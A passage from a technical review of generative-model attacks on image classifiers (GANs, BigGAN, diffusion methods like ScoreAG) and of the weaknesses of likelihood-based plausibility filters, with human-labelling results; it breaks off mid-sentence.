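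A generator turns a short code into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few class scores. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 112ε*K* for a generator with 100 inputs and 784 outputs, and about 1,612ε*K* for a classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs. A small change should therefore disturb the classifier more than the generator, so the classifier is the more likely source of a disagreement.

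The argument compares upper bounds for random matrices, and trained networks may behave differently. It also covers only small moves away from a code that already gives a good image, not codes that were bad from the start. For the 1s generated against the first classifier, people agreed with the generator's label less than half the time.

The majority vote also hides some disagreement among the labellers. All five workers chose the same label for only about half of the images, depending on the dataset. The generated digits were also not fully realistic. When workers saw one beside a real digit, they picked out the generated one 77% to 78% of the time. They picked out digits altered by pixel attacks 88% to 93% of the time, when those attacks were strong enough to fool the classifiers about as often as the generated digits did.

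### Retraining the generator

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* keeps the generator fixed and searches for codes whose images fool the classifier. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* instead changes the generator's parameters so that random codes tend to produce such images. Training combines the usual GAN loss with a loss for fooling the classifier. In the untargeted version, the second loss is the classifier's score for the intended class minus its highest score for any other class.

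Adding the two losses together works badly. When the researchers started with an untrained generator, the two gradients came to point in almost exactly opposite directions, so a step that made the images more deceptive also made them less realistic. The researchers therefore trained the generator normally first, and then combined the losses as

$$s(\ell_{\text{GAN}})\cdot s(\ell_{\text{fool}}), \qquad s(\ell) = \begin{cases} 1+e^{\ell} & \text{if } \ell\le 0\\ 2+\ell & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

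Once an image fools the classifier, ℓ<sub>fool</sub> is negative and *s* flattens out, so making the mistake more extreme barely lowers the loss. On MNIST, only one training step in ten used the combined loss. The others used the ordinary GAN loss, which pulled the images back towards real digits.

The human labels came from attacks on one of the certified classifiers that Song and colleagues had also tested. Among untargeted images that fooled it, 80% showed the intended digit. The researchers also sampled from the generator before this extra training and kept the images that the classifier got wrong. Only 66% of those showed the intended digit. As the selection formula predicts, training the generator to deceive made its labels more reliable. An ordinary generator rarely fools a strong classifier with an image of the intended digit, so bad images make up much of what the selection keeps.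 The extra training produces many more good images that fool the classifier, so the bad ones become a smaller share.

The formula also predicts more invalid images against stronger classifiers, which matches the results of the same experiments. The retrained generator's successful images showed the intended digit 90% of the time against an ordinary network and 80% of the time against the certified one.

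Retraining also makes the attack harder to defend against. In each round of one experiment, the researchers retrained the generator, added 80,000 of its images to the classifier's training data, and trained the classifier until it labelled nearly all of them as intended. After 30 rounds, a newly retrained generator could still fool the classifier more than 80% of the time. The same kind of defence soon stopped Song and colleagues' search, whose generator never changes.

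No one labelled the images from these rounds. The classifier learned from the labels given to the generator. If a fifth of those were wrong, as in the labelled experiment, each round added 16,000 mislabelled digits. Some of the generator's later successes may also have been digits that no longer showed the intended class.

The researchers also applied the method to ImageNet, using a large pretrained GAN called BigGAN. Within 40 training steps, more than 99% of the images from untargeted attacks fooled the classifier. In targeted attacks, however, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to 12. The human checks covered only MNIST.

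### Changing features inside the generator

A generator builds an image in layers. The early layers mostly determine large features, such as the shape of a building, and the later ones determine details, such as the texture of its bricks. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, used this structure to search for more varied changes than the latent code alone allows. They altered the numbers that one layer passes to the next:

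$$a_i = g_i(a_{i-1}) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here *g*<sub>i</sub> is the generator's *i*-th layer, *a*<sub>i</sub> is its output and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the change that the search chooses. The factor σ<sub>i</sub> scales each change to how much the corresponding value in *a*<sub>i</sub> normally varies. The search starts with a tight limit on the total size of the changes and gradually relaxes it until the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong label. In one example, the classifier labelled an image of a volcano "goldfish" after the search darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and put a rocky outcrop in the foreground.

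Dunn and colleagues had five judges vote on whether each original BigGAN image showed the intended class, showed something else, was unclear, or showed nothing meaningful. If a majority chose the intended class, the judges who had chosen it then voted on the altered version.

The first vote measures how reliable the generator's label is before any attack. On average, an experiment had 192 original images, and the judges rejected 53 of them, or about 28%. Dunn and colleagues had already dropped any images that the target classifier did not assign to the intended class. Most people can therefore reject an image even when the classifier's prediction matches the generator's label.

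The judges' standards may also have varied. The experiments on one classifier altered different layers but all started from nearly the same images. The judges rejected 69 of 164 originals in one experiment, but only 43 of 166 in another. A difference that large could change how good a generator or a filter appears.

Dunn and colleagues ran the searches before the judges voted, and each search took about a minute on one graphics card. Screening the original images first, with people or with a plausibility score, would have avoided more than a quarter of the searches. Someone would still have to check the altered images, since the search can change a good starting image so much that it no longer belongs to its original class.

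The experiments also found weaknesses that pixel attacks would miss. The table gives the average size of the change needed to produce the chosen wrong answer, so a larger number means a more robust classifier.

| Classifier | First six layers altered | Last six layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (Euclidean budget) | 33 | 141 |
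| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (per-pixel budget) | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the classifiers much more robust to changes in fine detail but less robust to changes in large features. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers rely mostly on texture, while adversarially trained ones learn to ignore it and depend more on large features, some of which are also unreliable. A search limited to small pixel changes would have found only the gain in robustness.

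### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image in many steps, so an attack has many chances to steer the result. *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called ScoreAG. The "score" is the gradient of the log-likelihood, meaning the direction in which a small change makes an image more plausible, rather than a plausibility rating for ranking candidates.

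At each step, ScoreAG combines the direction that makes the noisy image *x*<sub>t</sub> more plausible for class *y* with the direction that makes the classifier more likely to answer *ỹ*, the chosen wrong class:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t|y) \;+\; s_y\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p\big(f(\hat{x}_0)=\tilde{y}\,\big|\,x_t\big)$$

The classifier was not trained on noisy images, so the method gives it *x̂*₀, the generative model's current estimate of the finished image. Raising the strength *s*<sub>y</sub> favours fooling the classifier over plausibility, the opposite of raising λ in a penalised search.

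ScoreAG can also modify an existing photograph. A third term then penalises the squared difference between the result and the original. In one example, ScoreAG removed a small fish from a photograph of a tiger shark, and the classifier's answer changed to "hammer shark". Some pixels changed by as much as 188/255, far beyond any usual perturbation budget, but the shark was still clearly a tiger shark.

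Kollovieh and colleagues tested both versions with 60 people, who labelled 200 CIFAR-10-style images in four groups of 50. They could choose "Other / I don't know", and they saw the adversarial images before the unaltered ones. The most common answer for each image counted as its human label.

| Images | Classifier correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Photographs modified by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
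| Ordinary generated images | 94% | 94% |
| Adversarial images generated from scratch | 0% | 70% |

The attack moved the photographs an average Euclidean distance of 0.68 from the originals, 36% above the usual budget of 0.5. Most of the modified photographs still showed their class, probably because each started from a real photograph and stayed fairly close to it.

The images made from scratch had no such anchor, and Kollovieh and colleagues kept only those that the classifier got wrong. People failed to recognise 6% of the ordinary generated images. With *d* at 6%, the selection formula gives the observed 70% valid images if the attack fools the classifier on about 15% of the good ones. If the attack fooled the classifier more often than that, selection alone would have left a higher valid share, so the steering must also have spoiled some images. Kollovieh and colleagues describe the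 fall in accuracy at this setting as substantial, so selection and steering probably both reduced the valid share. The 70% comes from only 50 images, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

ScoreAG also reduced the accuracy of several adversarially trained classifiers to between 38% and 48%, while standard pixel attacks left it at 68% or more. The human study did not include images from ScoreAG's attacks on these classifiers. Attacks on robust classifiers are more likely to change what an image shows, so some of the additional errors may have been correct labels for the changed images.

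*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) steers a diffusion model in a similar way. Each step first makes the image more like the intended class and then shifts it slightly towards the wrong one. If the user supplies a reference photograph, the method also blends in the parts that matter most for its class. After finishing each image, the method improves the starting noise and begins again, for three rounds of up to 1,000 steps.

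The method uses the target classifier to choose which parts to blend in. If that classifier recognises boats by the surrounding water, the method may preserve the water and allow the boat to change. Using a separate model to identify the parts that define the class would be safer.

ScoreAdv's images fooled the ResNet-50 they were made to attack 97.6% of the time, and nine other classifiers 51.2% of the time on average. Huang and Tang count any generator output as an adversarial example if the classifier gives it the chosen wrong label. Their definition has no equivalent of *o*(*x*), the label people would give. They measured image quality with four automatic metrics, which compare the images with real ones or with the originals, and collected no human labels, so a convincing picture of the wrong class could score well for realism.

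An image that fools many classifiers is also ambiguous evidence if nobody has checked its label. If a picture of a horse has turned into a deer, every good classifier should label it a deer. Song and colleagues therefore removed the images that people rejected before testing the rest on other classifiers. Three networks without guarantees labelled 93% to 95% of the noise-free images correctly, and two certified networks labelled 77% and 84% correctly. Most of the images that people had accepted therefore exposed a mistake specific to the classifier under attack.

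Recent work on diffusion attacks includes the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) and the attack method in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026). In a 2026 study with human labels, Reznik and colleagues avoided relying on the generator's label by looking for images on which two classifiers disagreed. If such an image clearly shows one of the two classes, at least one classifier is wrong, whatever the generator was supposed to produce. This method does not help with images that show neither class.

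### Inside the generator or through a filter

When a search starts from a labelled photograph, a person has usually seen the original and named its class, but an image generated from a random code is labelled with the class the generator was meant to produce. Nobody has checked that the image shows that class, and the search then selects images that a classifier assigns to a different one. Labels can therefore be wrong much more often among the selected images than among the generator's ordinary outputs.

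A generator also cannot produce every image on which a classifier fails. The MNIST generator in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* turns a code of 128 numbers into 784 pixels. Its outputs lie on a surface of at most 128 dimensions in a 784-dimensional space, so it cannot produce almost all possible images. Even adding a little noise to one of its own outputs usually gives an image it cannot produce. A search over codes therefore cannot find most of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary classifier without changing what people see, although a search over pixels finds them easily.

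A generator also cannot produce some ordinary-looking images. Dunn and colleagues warn that GANs "drop modes", meaning that they fail to learn some of the variation in their training data. A GAN trained on photographs of retrievers might never generate one in a diving mask, even if the training data included a few. Dunn and colleagues also doubt that changes to a generator's internal features could represent every variation that matters. For example, the GAN detector that Wang and colleagues tested had a generator that could not reproduce even unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

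With added noise, altered internal features or a retrained generator, the search can find more kinds of mistake than it can with a fixed generator and codes close to random ones. But these changes also move the search away from the images that the generator learned to produce for each class, so the labels need more checking.

A filter that scores images with a generative model may miss the same plausible images, and could give the retriever in the mask a very low score. But the rejected images still exist, so people can label a sample of them to measure the filter's recall. A search inside a generator leaves no such record, because it never reaches the images that the generator cannot produce. Finding those images requires another source, such as a pixel search or newly collected photographs.

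A filter can also screen the generator's outputs before people label them. Suppose the filter passes 60% of valid images and 10% of the others, as in the earlier example. If 70% of the generator's images are valid, as with those ScoreAG makes from scratch, the filter reduces the labels needed per valid image from 1.43 to 1.07. If only 40% are valid, it reduces them from 2.5 to 1.25. The filter discards 40% of the valid images in both cases, so it is less worthwhile when the generator already produces few invalid ones.

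The filter should use a model trained separately from the generator. A GAN's own discriminator is a poor choice because the generator was trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

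## When a high-scoring image is not recognisable

Generative models often give flat, blurred or superimposed images a higher likelihood than real photographs, and a search for higher scores will tend to find such images. The scores can therefore be unreliable even when the scoring model is trained separately from the generator.

### The densest image is not a typical one

A likelihood is a density, so the chance that a model produces an image from some region is roughly the density there multiplied by the region's volume. In thousands of dimensions, the volume can matter more than the density.

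A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 32 × 32 pixels. As a toy model, suppose that each number independently follows a standard normal distribution, with 0 as mid-grey. The log-density of an image *x* is then

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2.$$

The log-density is highest when every number is 0, which gives a flat grey square. A typical sample has ‖*x*‖² of about 3,072, so its log-density is about 1,536 nats lower (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits). Yet the model practically never produces anything close to the grey square. Its samples lie about 55.4 units from it, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, and fewer than one in a trillion comes within 50. This is because the density falls with distance *r* as e<sup>−*r*²/2</sup>, but the volume at that distance grows as *r*<sup>3071</sup>, and the product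 peaks at about 55.4.

The samples therefore occupy a thin shell, called the typical set. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives this as the reason an image with a high likelihood can still be atypical. A filter that sets only a minimum likelihood accepts everything in the space the shell encloses. Halving a sample's contrast raises its log-density by 1,152 nats, and averaging two samples pixel by pixel gives an image that scores 768 nats higher than either. The log-densities of genuine samples have a standard deviation of only 39 nats, so both altered images would score higher than practically every genuine one.

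### Blank images, cartoons and blurs

Models of real photographs show the same pattern as the toy model, whose samples are pure noise. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Many diffusion samplers add a little randomness at every denoising step. The paper's sampler runs normally down to a chosen noise level, then removes the remaining noise without adding randomness, which steers it towards higher-density images. Starting this second stage at a high noise level produced blank images, a moderate level produced cartoon-like drawings even though the training data contained no cartoons, and a low level produced blurry pictures.

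The table gives the average negative log-likelihood in bits per number in the image. A lower value means a more likely image, and values can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest samples |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.2 | −2.7 |
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.8 | −1.2 |

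For the faces, a gap of 5 bits across 196,608 numbers comes to nearly a million bits.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred 192 real photographs of faces at six strengths. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across all 1,344 images, the likelihood had a 97% correlation with how much the image could be compressed as a PNG file. Six-sevenths of those images were blurred copies, so the correlation may be weaker among ordinary photographs.

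Their explanation is that a simple image has fewer independent ways to vary. Suppose images of some kind lie near a *d*-dimensional surface in a *D*-dimensional space, and the model spreads them out slightly with noise of size σ. Their density is then proportional to σ<sup>−(*D*−*d*)</sup>. With σ at 0.01, 100 fewer directions of variation add about 460 nats to the log-density, whatever the image shows.

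Some of these high-density images are recognisable, such as a cartoon of a face. But the score keeps rising as blurring removes the features people need to recognise an image, which is a problem for a filter. *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models* (Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect with a flow model. Ordinary ImageNet photographs had a negative log-likelihood of 3.4, where lower means more likely, compared with 2.9 for a collection of unusual photographs close to ImageNet's, 2.5 for artistic renditions and 1.2 for sketches. A filter should pass a clear sketch, but the model probably scores it highly because most of it is blank paper.

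### Why likelihood favours simple images

To test how general this preference is, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the density that various models gave them. The rankings from a diffusion model and from PixelCNN++ correlated at 0.89. Both also agreed well with a ranking by compressed file size, with smooth, uncluttered photographs at the top.

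Lu and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the training data contained many simple images. They retrained three models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex, and then on the single lowest-density image. The table gives the correlation between each retrained model's ranking and that of the fully trained model, with ranges covering two stages of training.

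| Model | Most complex 10% | One complex image | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT (predicts pixels in sequence) | 0.80–0.94 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.03 |
| Glow (flow) | 1.00 | 0.84–0.89 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91–0.98 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Even when trained on a single complicated picture, Glow and iGPT gave higher scores to new, simple pictures. PixelCNN++ did not, apparently because it learned the colours and textures of its training picture. Simpler images also scored higher among photographs of eagles alone, so scoring each class separately would not remove the effect.

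Eric Nalisnick and colleagues had earlier proposed that these models assign higher likelihoods to datasets whose pixels vary less. This fits the best-known case, in which a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives photographs of house numbers from SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows the same result for a flow trained on celebrity faces, and reports that the effect is strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. But variance cannot explain a result from Lu and colleagues. When they added very faint noise to the SVHN images, the likelihood of those images dropped below that of the CIFAR-10 images, even though their pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

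That experiment also suggests a problem with filters. An attack on an ordinary classifier adds a faint pattern that people do not notice, and the resulting candidates are among the easiest to label. If the pattern lowers the likelihood as much as the noise did, a filter will reject these candidates and pass blurred ones.

Scoring an image by a diffusion model's denoising error has a similar weakness. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this score with a large diffusion model trained on ImageNet. The score distinguished ImageNet images from a collection of plant and animal photographs reasonably well, but failed badly on close-ups of textures such as stripes. The model often denoised the textures accurately although it had never trained on them, so a filter using this score could accept images that contain texture but no object,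 which it should reject.

### Tests of typicality and corrections for complexity

One proposed repair is to reject images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. A typicality test accepts a single image if

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H\big| \le \epsilon,$$

where *H* is the entropy, the average of −log *p*(*x*) over images from the model's own distribution. According to *LACToS* (2026), a method for finding unfamiliar regions within images, earlier studies found typicality more effective than likelihood for detecting unfamiliar images, especially in high dimensions. In the toy model, the test easily rejects the grey square, whose log-density is 39 standard deviations above the average.

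However, the test accepts a slightly brighter square. If all 3,072 numbers equal 1, ‖*x*‖² is exactly 3,072 and the likelihood is perfectly typical. A test based on the average of the numbers would reject this square, because that average is normally within about 0.02 of zero, but it would accept the original grey square. Li, Lu and colleagues use this pair of measurements to argue that typicality always depends on which feature someone chooses to measure, and that this choice can be arbitrary.

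Adding noise can also defeat the test. SVHN images have a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, but a lower one once they are slightly noisy, so some smaller amount of noise gives them a typical likelihood. Adding noise to a blurred candidate should have the same effect. A strict upper limit on likelihood would also reject some simple images that anyone could label, such as an aeroplane against a clear sky.

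*SCOPED* (2025) tests typicality with a diffusion model by comparing the slope of the log-density with its curvature. For the toy model, the squared slope and the curvature are about equal at a typical sample, but the slope is zero at the grey square. The raw values differ between datasets, noise levels and models, and are unreliable on their own. *SCOPED* therefore measures them on real images first, then scores a new image by how common its value is among those measurements. The held-out images used to set a filter's class thresholds could also provide these reference measurements.

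Joan Serrà and colleagues proposed correcting for complexity directly. If *L*(*x*) is the size of the compressed image in bits, the corrected score is

$$S(x) = \log_2 p(x) + L(x).$$

A blank image has a high likelihood but a tiny file, so correcting the likelihood for file size should roughly cancel its advantage. Lu and colleagues applied a version of this correction to Glow, using JPEG files. The corrected ranking still had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by file size, and 0.98 with the uncorrected ranking from PixelCNN++. They conclude that such corrections can help to separate two particular datasets but do little to reduce the tendency of simple images to score higher.

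*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists other fixes, including one that penalises disagreement among several models. It criticises them all for reducing the evidence to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps the likelihoods from every part of the model, but judges whole batches of images, so it could show that a search has gone wrong without showing which candidates to discard.

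Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, alters each image before a flow scores it, with larger changes to images that are less similar to a stored set of familiar ones. On standard benchmarks, familiar images then received higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The method worked even when the flow received meaningless noise in place of the image. Much of the useful information must therefore come from the similarity measure, which a filter could use without the flow.

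Scoring features instead of pixels is a more direct way to ignore irrelevant detail. Sehwag and colleagues fit a normal distribution to a classifier's internal responses for each class, and use the negative log-likelihood under it as a "hardness score". For an image with features *f*(*x*), and a class with mean μ<sub>y</sub> and covariance Σ<sub>y</sub>, the score is

$$H(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(f(x)-\mu_y)^{T}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_y) + \ln\det\Sigma_y + k\ln 2\pi\Big],$$

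where *k* is the number of features. Unlike the diffusion model's likelihood, this score agreed with two measures of how many similar photographs lie nearby.

A classifier learns only the features that help it tell its own classes apart, though. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats'. The distance from the nearest class ranked a dog as less familiar than a training-class image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A filter built on that network could not detect that an attack had turned a cat into a dog.

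### Ten thousand bits for the image, three for its class

Even a likelihood without this preference would provide little information about the class. If ten classes are equally common, naming one provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A good model of CIFAR-10 needs about 3.3 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 10,000 bits in total. Knowing the class therefore reduces that total by at most about 3.3 bits, the amount needed for one of those numbers.

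Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain how this affects training. The usual objective splits into two parts:

$$-\log p(x,y) = -\log p(x) \;-\; \log p(y|x)$$

A model that gives all ten classes equal probability loses 3.3 bits in the second part, which it can easily recover by predicting the background slightly better. The table shows how well various models classify images when trained only for likelihood, and when also trained to predict the right class.

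| Model | Training | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | Likelihood only | 96.9% | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Flow | Extra reward for the class | 99.0% | 83.2% | 3.54 |
| Flow | Class kept in a separate part of the latent code | 99.3% | 84.0% | 3.53 |
| PixelCNN++ | Likelihood only | not given | 25.5% | 3.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | Extra reward for the class | not given | 85.8% | 3.34 |

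On CIFAR-10, the flow with the best likelihood was the least accurate of the three. Of the two PixelCNN++ models, the one with the better likelihood was also less accurate, by a wide margin. Choosing a scoring model by its likelihood could therefore result in a poor filter.

An accurate model has a related problem. To assign 99.999% probability to the right class, it needs a log-likelihood under that class only about 20 bits higher than under each of the others. The log-likelihoods of ordinary samples from Karczewski and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had a standard deviation of about 1,500 bits. If an attack turned a horse into an obvious dog, the image's log-likelihood under "horse" could fall by only 20 bits, which is too little for any test with a fixed threshold to separate it from ordinary horses. Fetaya and colleagues found that, on real test images, the log-likelihood gap between the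 right class and the most probable wrong one was much smaller than the normal variation between images.

Absolute tests should at least catch images that belong to no class. Fetaya and colleagues checked this by blending pairs of images from different classes pixel by pixel, as Baum and Lang had done to make their queries. On MNIST, the likelihood dropped sharply between the two digits, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the threshold throughout the blend. On CIFAR-10, the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than the real photographs. Every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, although the same threshold rejected 21% of real test photographs.

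To find out why, they put MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The flow still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but its likelihoods for blends now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The digits were as easy to tell apart as before, so the cause was the large amount of background detail unrelated to the class. A filter that works on plain digits may therefore fail on photographs even if its classifier remains accurate.

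### Ratios against a background model

Subtracting a second log-likelihood can cancel the cost of this detail. The score becomes

$$\log p(x|y) - \log p_0(x),$$

where *p*₀ is a background model. The choice of *p*₀ decides what the score can detect. If *p*₀ is the average over the known classes, the score is another form of the posterior. It can then reveal that a horse has become a dog, but a blank image may still pass because one class explains it slightly better than the rest. Rejecting blank images requires a *p*₀ that covers images with no recognisable subject.

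Li, Lu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using a ratio. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image comes from an unfamiliar source depends on *p*(*x*|unfamiliar)/*p*(*x*), not on *p*(*x*) alone. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with variance 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. Even a perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, but the odds that the point is unfamiliar are about 3,000 times higher at 2 than at −2. When Li, Lu and colleagues compared flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

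It is hard to predict what the unfamiliar images will look like. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. A filter has an advantage here because *p*₀ could be trained on real examples of unrecognisable candidates, the ones people marked "N/A". But those examples would come from one search, and a different attack might produce failures that look nothing like them.

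### When an attack leaves no trace

A ratio depends on the model being right about which class fits better. Fetaya and colleagues asked whether a very accurate model is guaranteed to detect attacks on its own classifications. An attack that lowers the likelihood of the true class also lowers the total likelihood, so a threshold can catch it, unless the likelihood of a wrong class rises to compensate.

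They proved that even a nearly perfect model can leave room for this. The following numbers illustrate their construction in 3,072 dimensions:

- Class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell, between 1 and 1.01 units from the centre. One example in a thousand lies inside the shell, within 1 unit.
- Class B lies almost entirely between 2 and 3 units from the centre. One example in a million lies within 1 unit.
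- The model is exactly right about B, but spreads A evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01.

The outer ball has about 2 × 10¹³ times the volume of the inner one, so the model places practically none of A inside the inner ball. Only one example of A in a thousand is actually there, so this error barely affects the model's overall fit. But an attacker can move almost any example of A into the inner ball by changing it by at most 0.01. A is really 1,000 times as common as B there, while the model gives B about 19 million times the density of A. The move raises the total likelihood, so no minimum likelihood threshold detects the attack.

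This mistake would do less harm in a filter than in a classifier. The moved point still belongs to A, and its likelihood under A has not changed, so an absolute test correctly accepts it. The likelihood ratio test rejects it, so the labellers miss a valid candidate but do not receive an unrecognisable one. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that photographs have this geometry.

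### Searches that find the score's mistakes

The bad images so far have mostly been accidents, but a search that deliberately raises a score will find many more. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to raise a classifier's confidence, with nothing to keep the images natural. People could not recognise the resulting "fooling images", some of which looked like television static, but the networks labelled them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence.

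Adding a generative model's likelihood to the search does not necessarily prevent this. In the earlier example with a single number, a penalised search returned 2, a believable member of the class. In the 3,072-dimensional toy model, suppose that usefulness depends only on the first number:

$$\max_x\; 0.2\,x_1 - \frac{0.1}{2}\|x\|^2$$

The first number again becomes 2, but the penalty pushes the other 3,071 to zero. The result is a grey square with one altered number, and its log-density is 1,534 nats above that of a typical sample. Raising the penalty only makes the square more uniform. Penalising distance from a typical likelihood would avoid this result, but it could still allow the brighter square.

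Fetaya and colleagues tested attacks that target both a flow's classification and its likelihood test. Their gradient attack is a version of Carlini–Wagner. Their boundary attack starts from a different image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong. The table gives the share of attacks on one of their flows that changed the classification without detection, within a Euclidean distance of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

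| Images | Attack | Targets the classification only | Also targets the likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient | 0% | 17% |
| MNIST | Boundary | 43% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient | 0% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary | 67% | 100% |

The second boundary attack had to keep the likelihood above the threshold at every step. On MNIST it could not get from one digit to another, because the blends in between scored too low. On CIFAR-10 all the blends passed, so it could get from one class to another. The gradient attack alone would have made the CIFAR-10 test look fairly safe, so a filter needs testing against several kinds of search.

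Searches over latent codes can also leave the region where the generative model is reliable. A generator with a code of 128 normally distributed numbers is trained almost entirely on codes of length close to √128, or 11.3. A code in which every number is 3 has a length of 34, so training did not determine what the generator produces from it. Song and colleagues discouraged such codes by penalising large moves from a random starting code. Huijser and van Gemert did so by keeping the search inside a sphere around the codes of real images.

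Reddy and colleagues' penalty on distance from the centre also removes extreme codes, but a strong penalty pulls the search towards the all-zero code, which is as untypical of the codes as the grey square is of the toy images. Rescaling each code to a length of 11.3 avoids both extremes:

$$z \;\to\; \sqrt{128}\;\frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

Limiting the latent code cannot fix a generator that produces poor images from ordinary codes. In Dunn and colleagues' study, judges rejected 28% of BigGAN's images before any attack had altered them.

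### A second scorer

Sehwag and colleagues ran into the same problem when they steered a diffusion model towards unusual members of each class by raising the hardness score. Gentle steering worked, but strong steering produced poor images, because a badly drawn object also counts as unusual. They added a second score from a network trained to tell real images from generated ones. In their examples, this restored important parts of the objects and improved an automatic measure of realism.

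However, a search that uses the second score can exploit that score's mistakes too. Sehwag and colleagues therefore checked their results with two measures of distance from real photographs that the search did not optimise. A filter should likewise include at least one scorer that the search does not use.

A second scorer can reveal how much the first overestimates an image's plausibility, but it reveals less if the two share errors. Suppose each candidate's score is its true plausibility plus an independent error, both following standard normal distributions. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an expected score of about 4.6, half of which is error. A second scorer with independent errors would give that candidate about 2.3 on average, revealing the full overestimate. If the two scorers share half of their error variance, the second would give it about 3.4 on average, revealing only half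 of the overestimate.

Two models trained separately can still make correlated errors. The diffusion model and PixelCNN++ that Lu and colleagues compared differ in design and training data, yet their rankings had a correlation of 0.89, and both would probably pass the same blurred candidate. A feature-based score complements a likelihood better because it tends to make different mistakes. It also has weaknesses, as Sehwag and colleagues acknowledge. Classifier features are often biased towards texture and background, so a search can change the score a great deal just by removing the background.

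## Comparing plausibility scores with human judgements

A second scorer can reveal some of the first one's mistakes, but only people can determine whether an image is recognisable. Their judgements depend on the question, the answer options and the time allowed, so the same plausibility score can match human judgements well in one study and poorly in another.

### Two questions about an image

Researchers can test whether an image is recognisable by showing it to people by itself and asking which class it belongs to, with "none of these" as an option. Realism needs a different test, in which people pick out the altered image from a pair or rate how modified an image looks.

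An image can be recognisable but have changed class, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), a study with 364 human assessors, sorts images into those that still show their intended class, those that show another class, and invalid ones. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately reports the share of images that kept their label, the share that people marked "Unsure", and a realism rating from 0 to 1.

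People find it easier to confirm a label than to choose one. Mechanical Turk workers checked 300 images from *DILLEMA* (2025), a method that alters images with language and diffusion models, and found only one that no longer matched its label. The images were a random sample of all the method's output, and wrong labels are usually more common among images that fool a classifier.

The way a study handles disagreements between raters also affects its results. For altered driving scenes, *DILLEMA* dropped any question on which the workers reached no consensus. Of 15 questions about whether a pedestrian was still there, it dropped two, and 11 of the remaining 13 images (85%) passed. Counting the two disputed images as failures would have lowered the pass rate to 73%.

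Raw agreement can also look impressive when one answer is much more common than the others. Two raters who each answer "yes" to a random 90% of images will agree on 82% of them. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for this:

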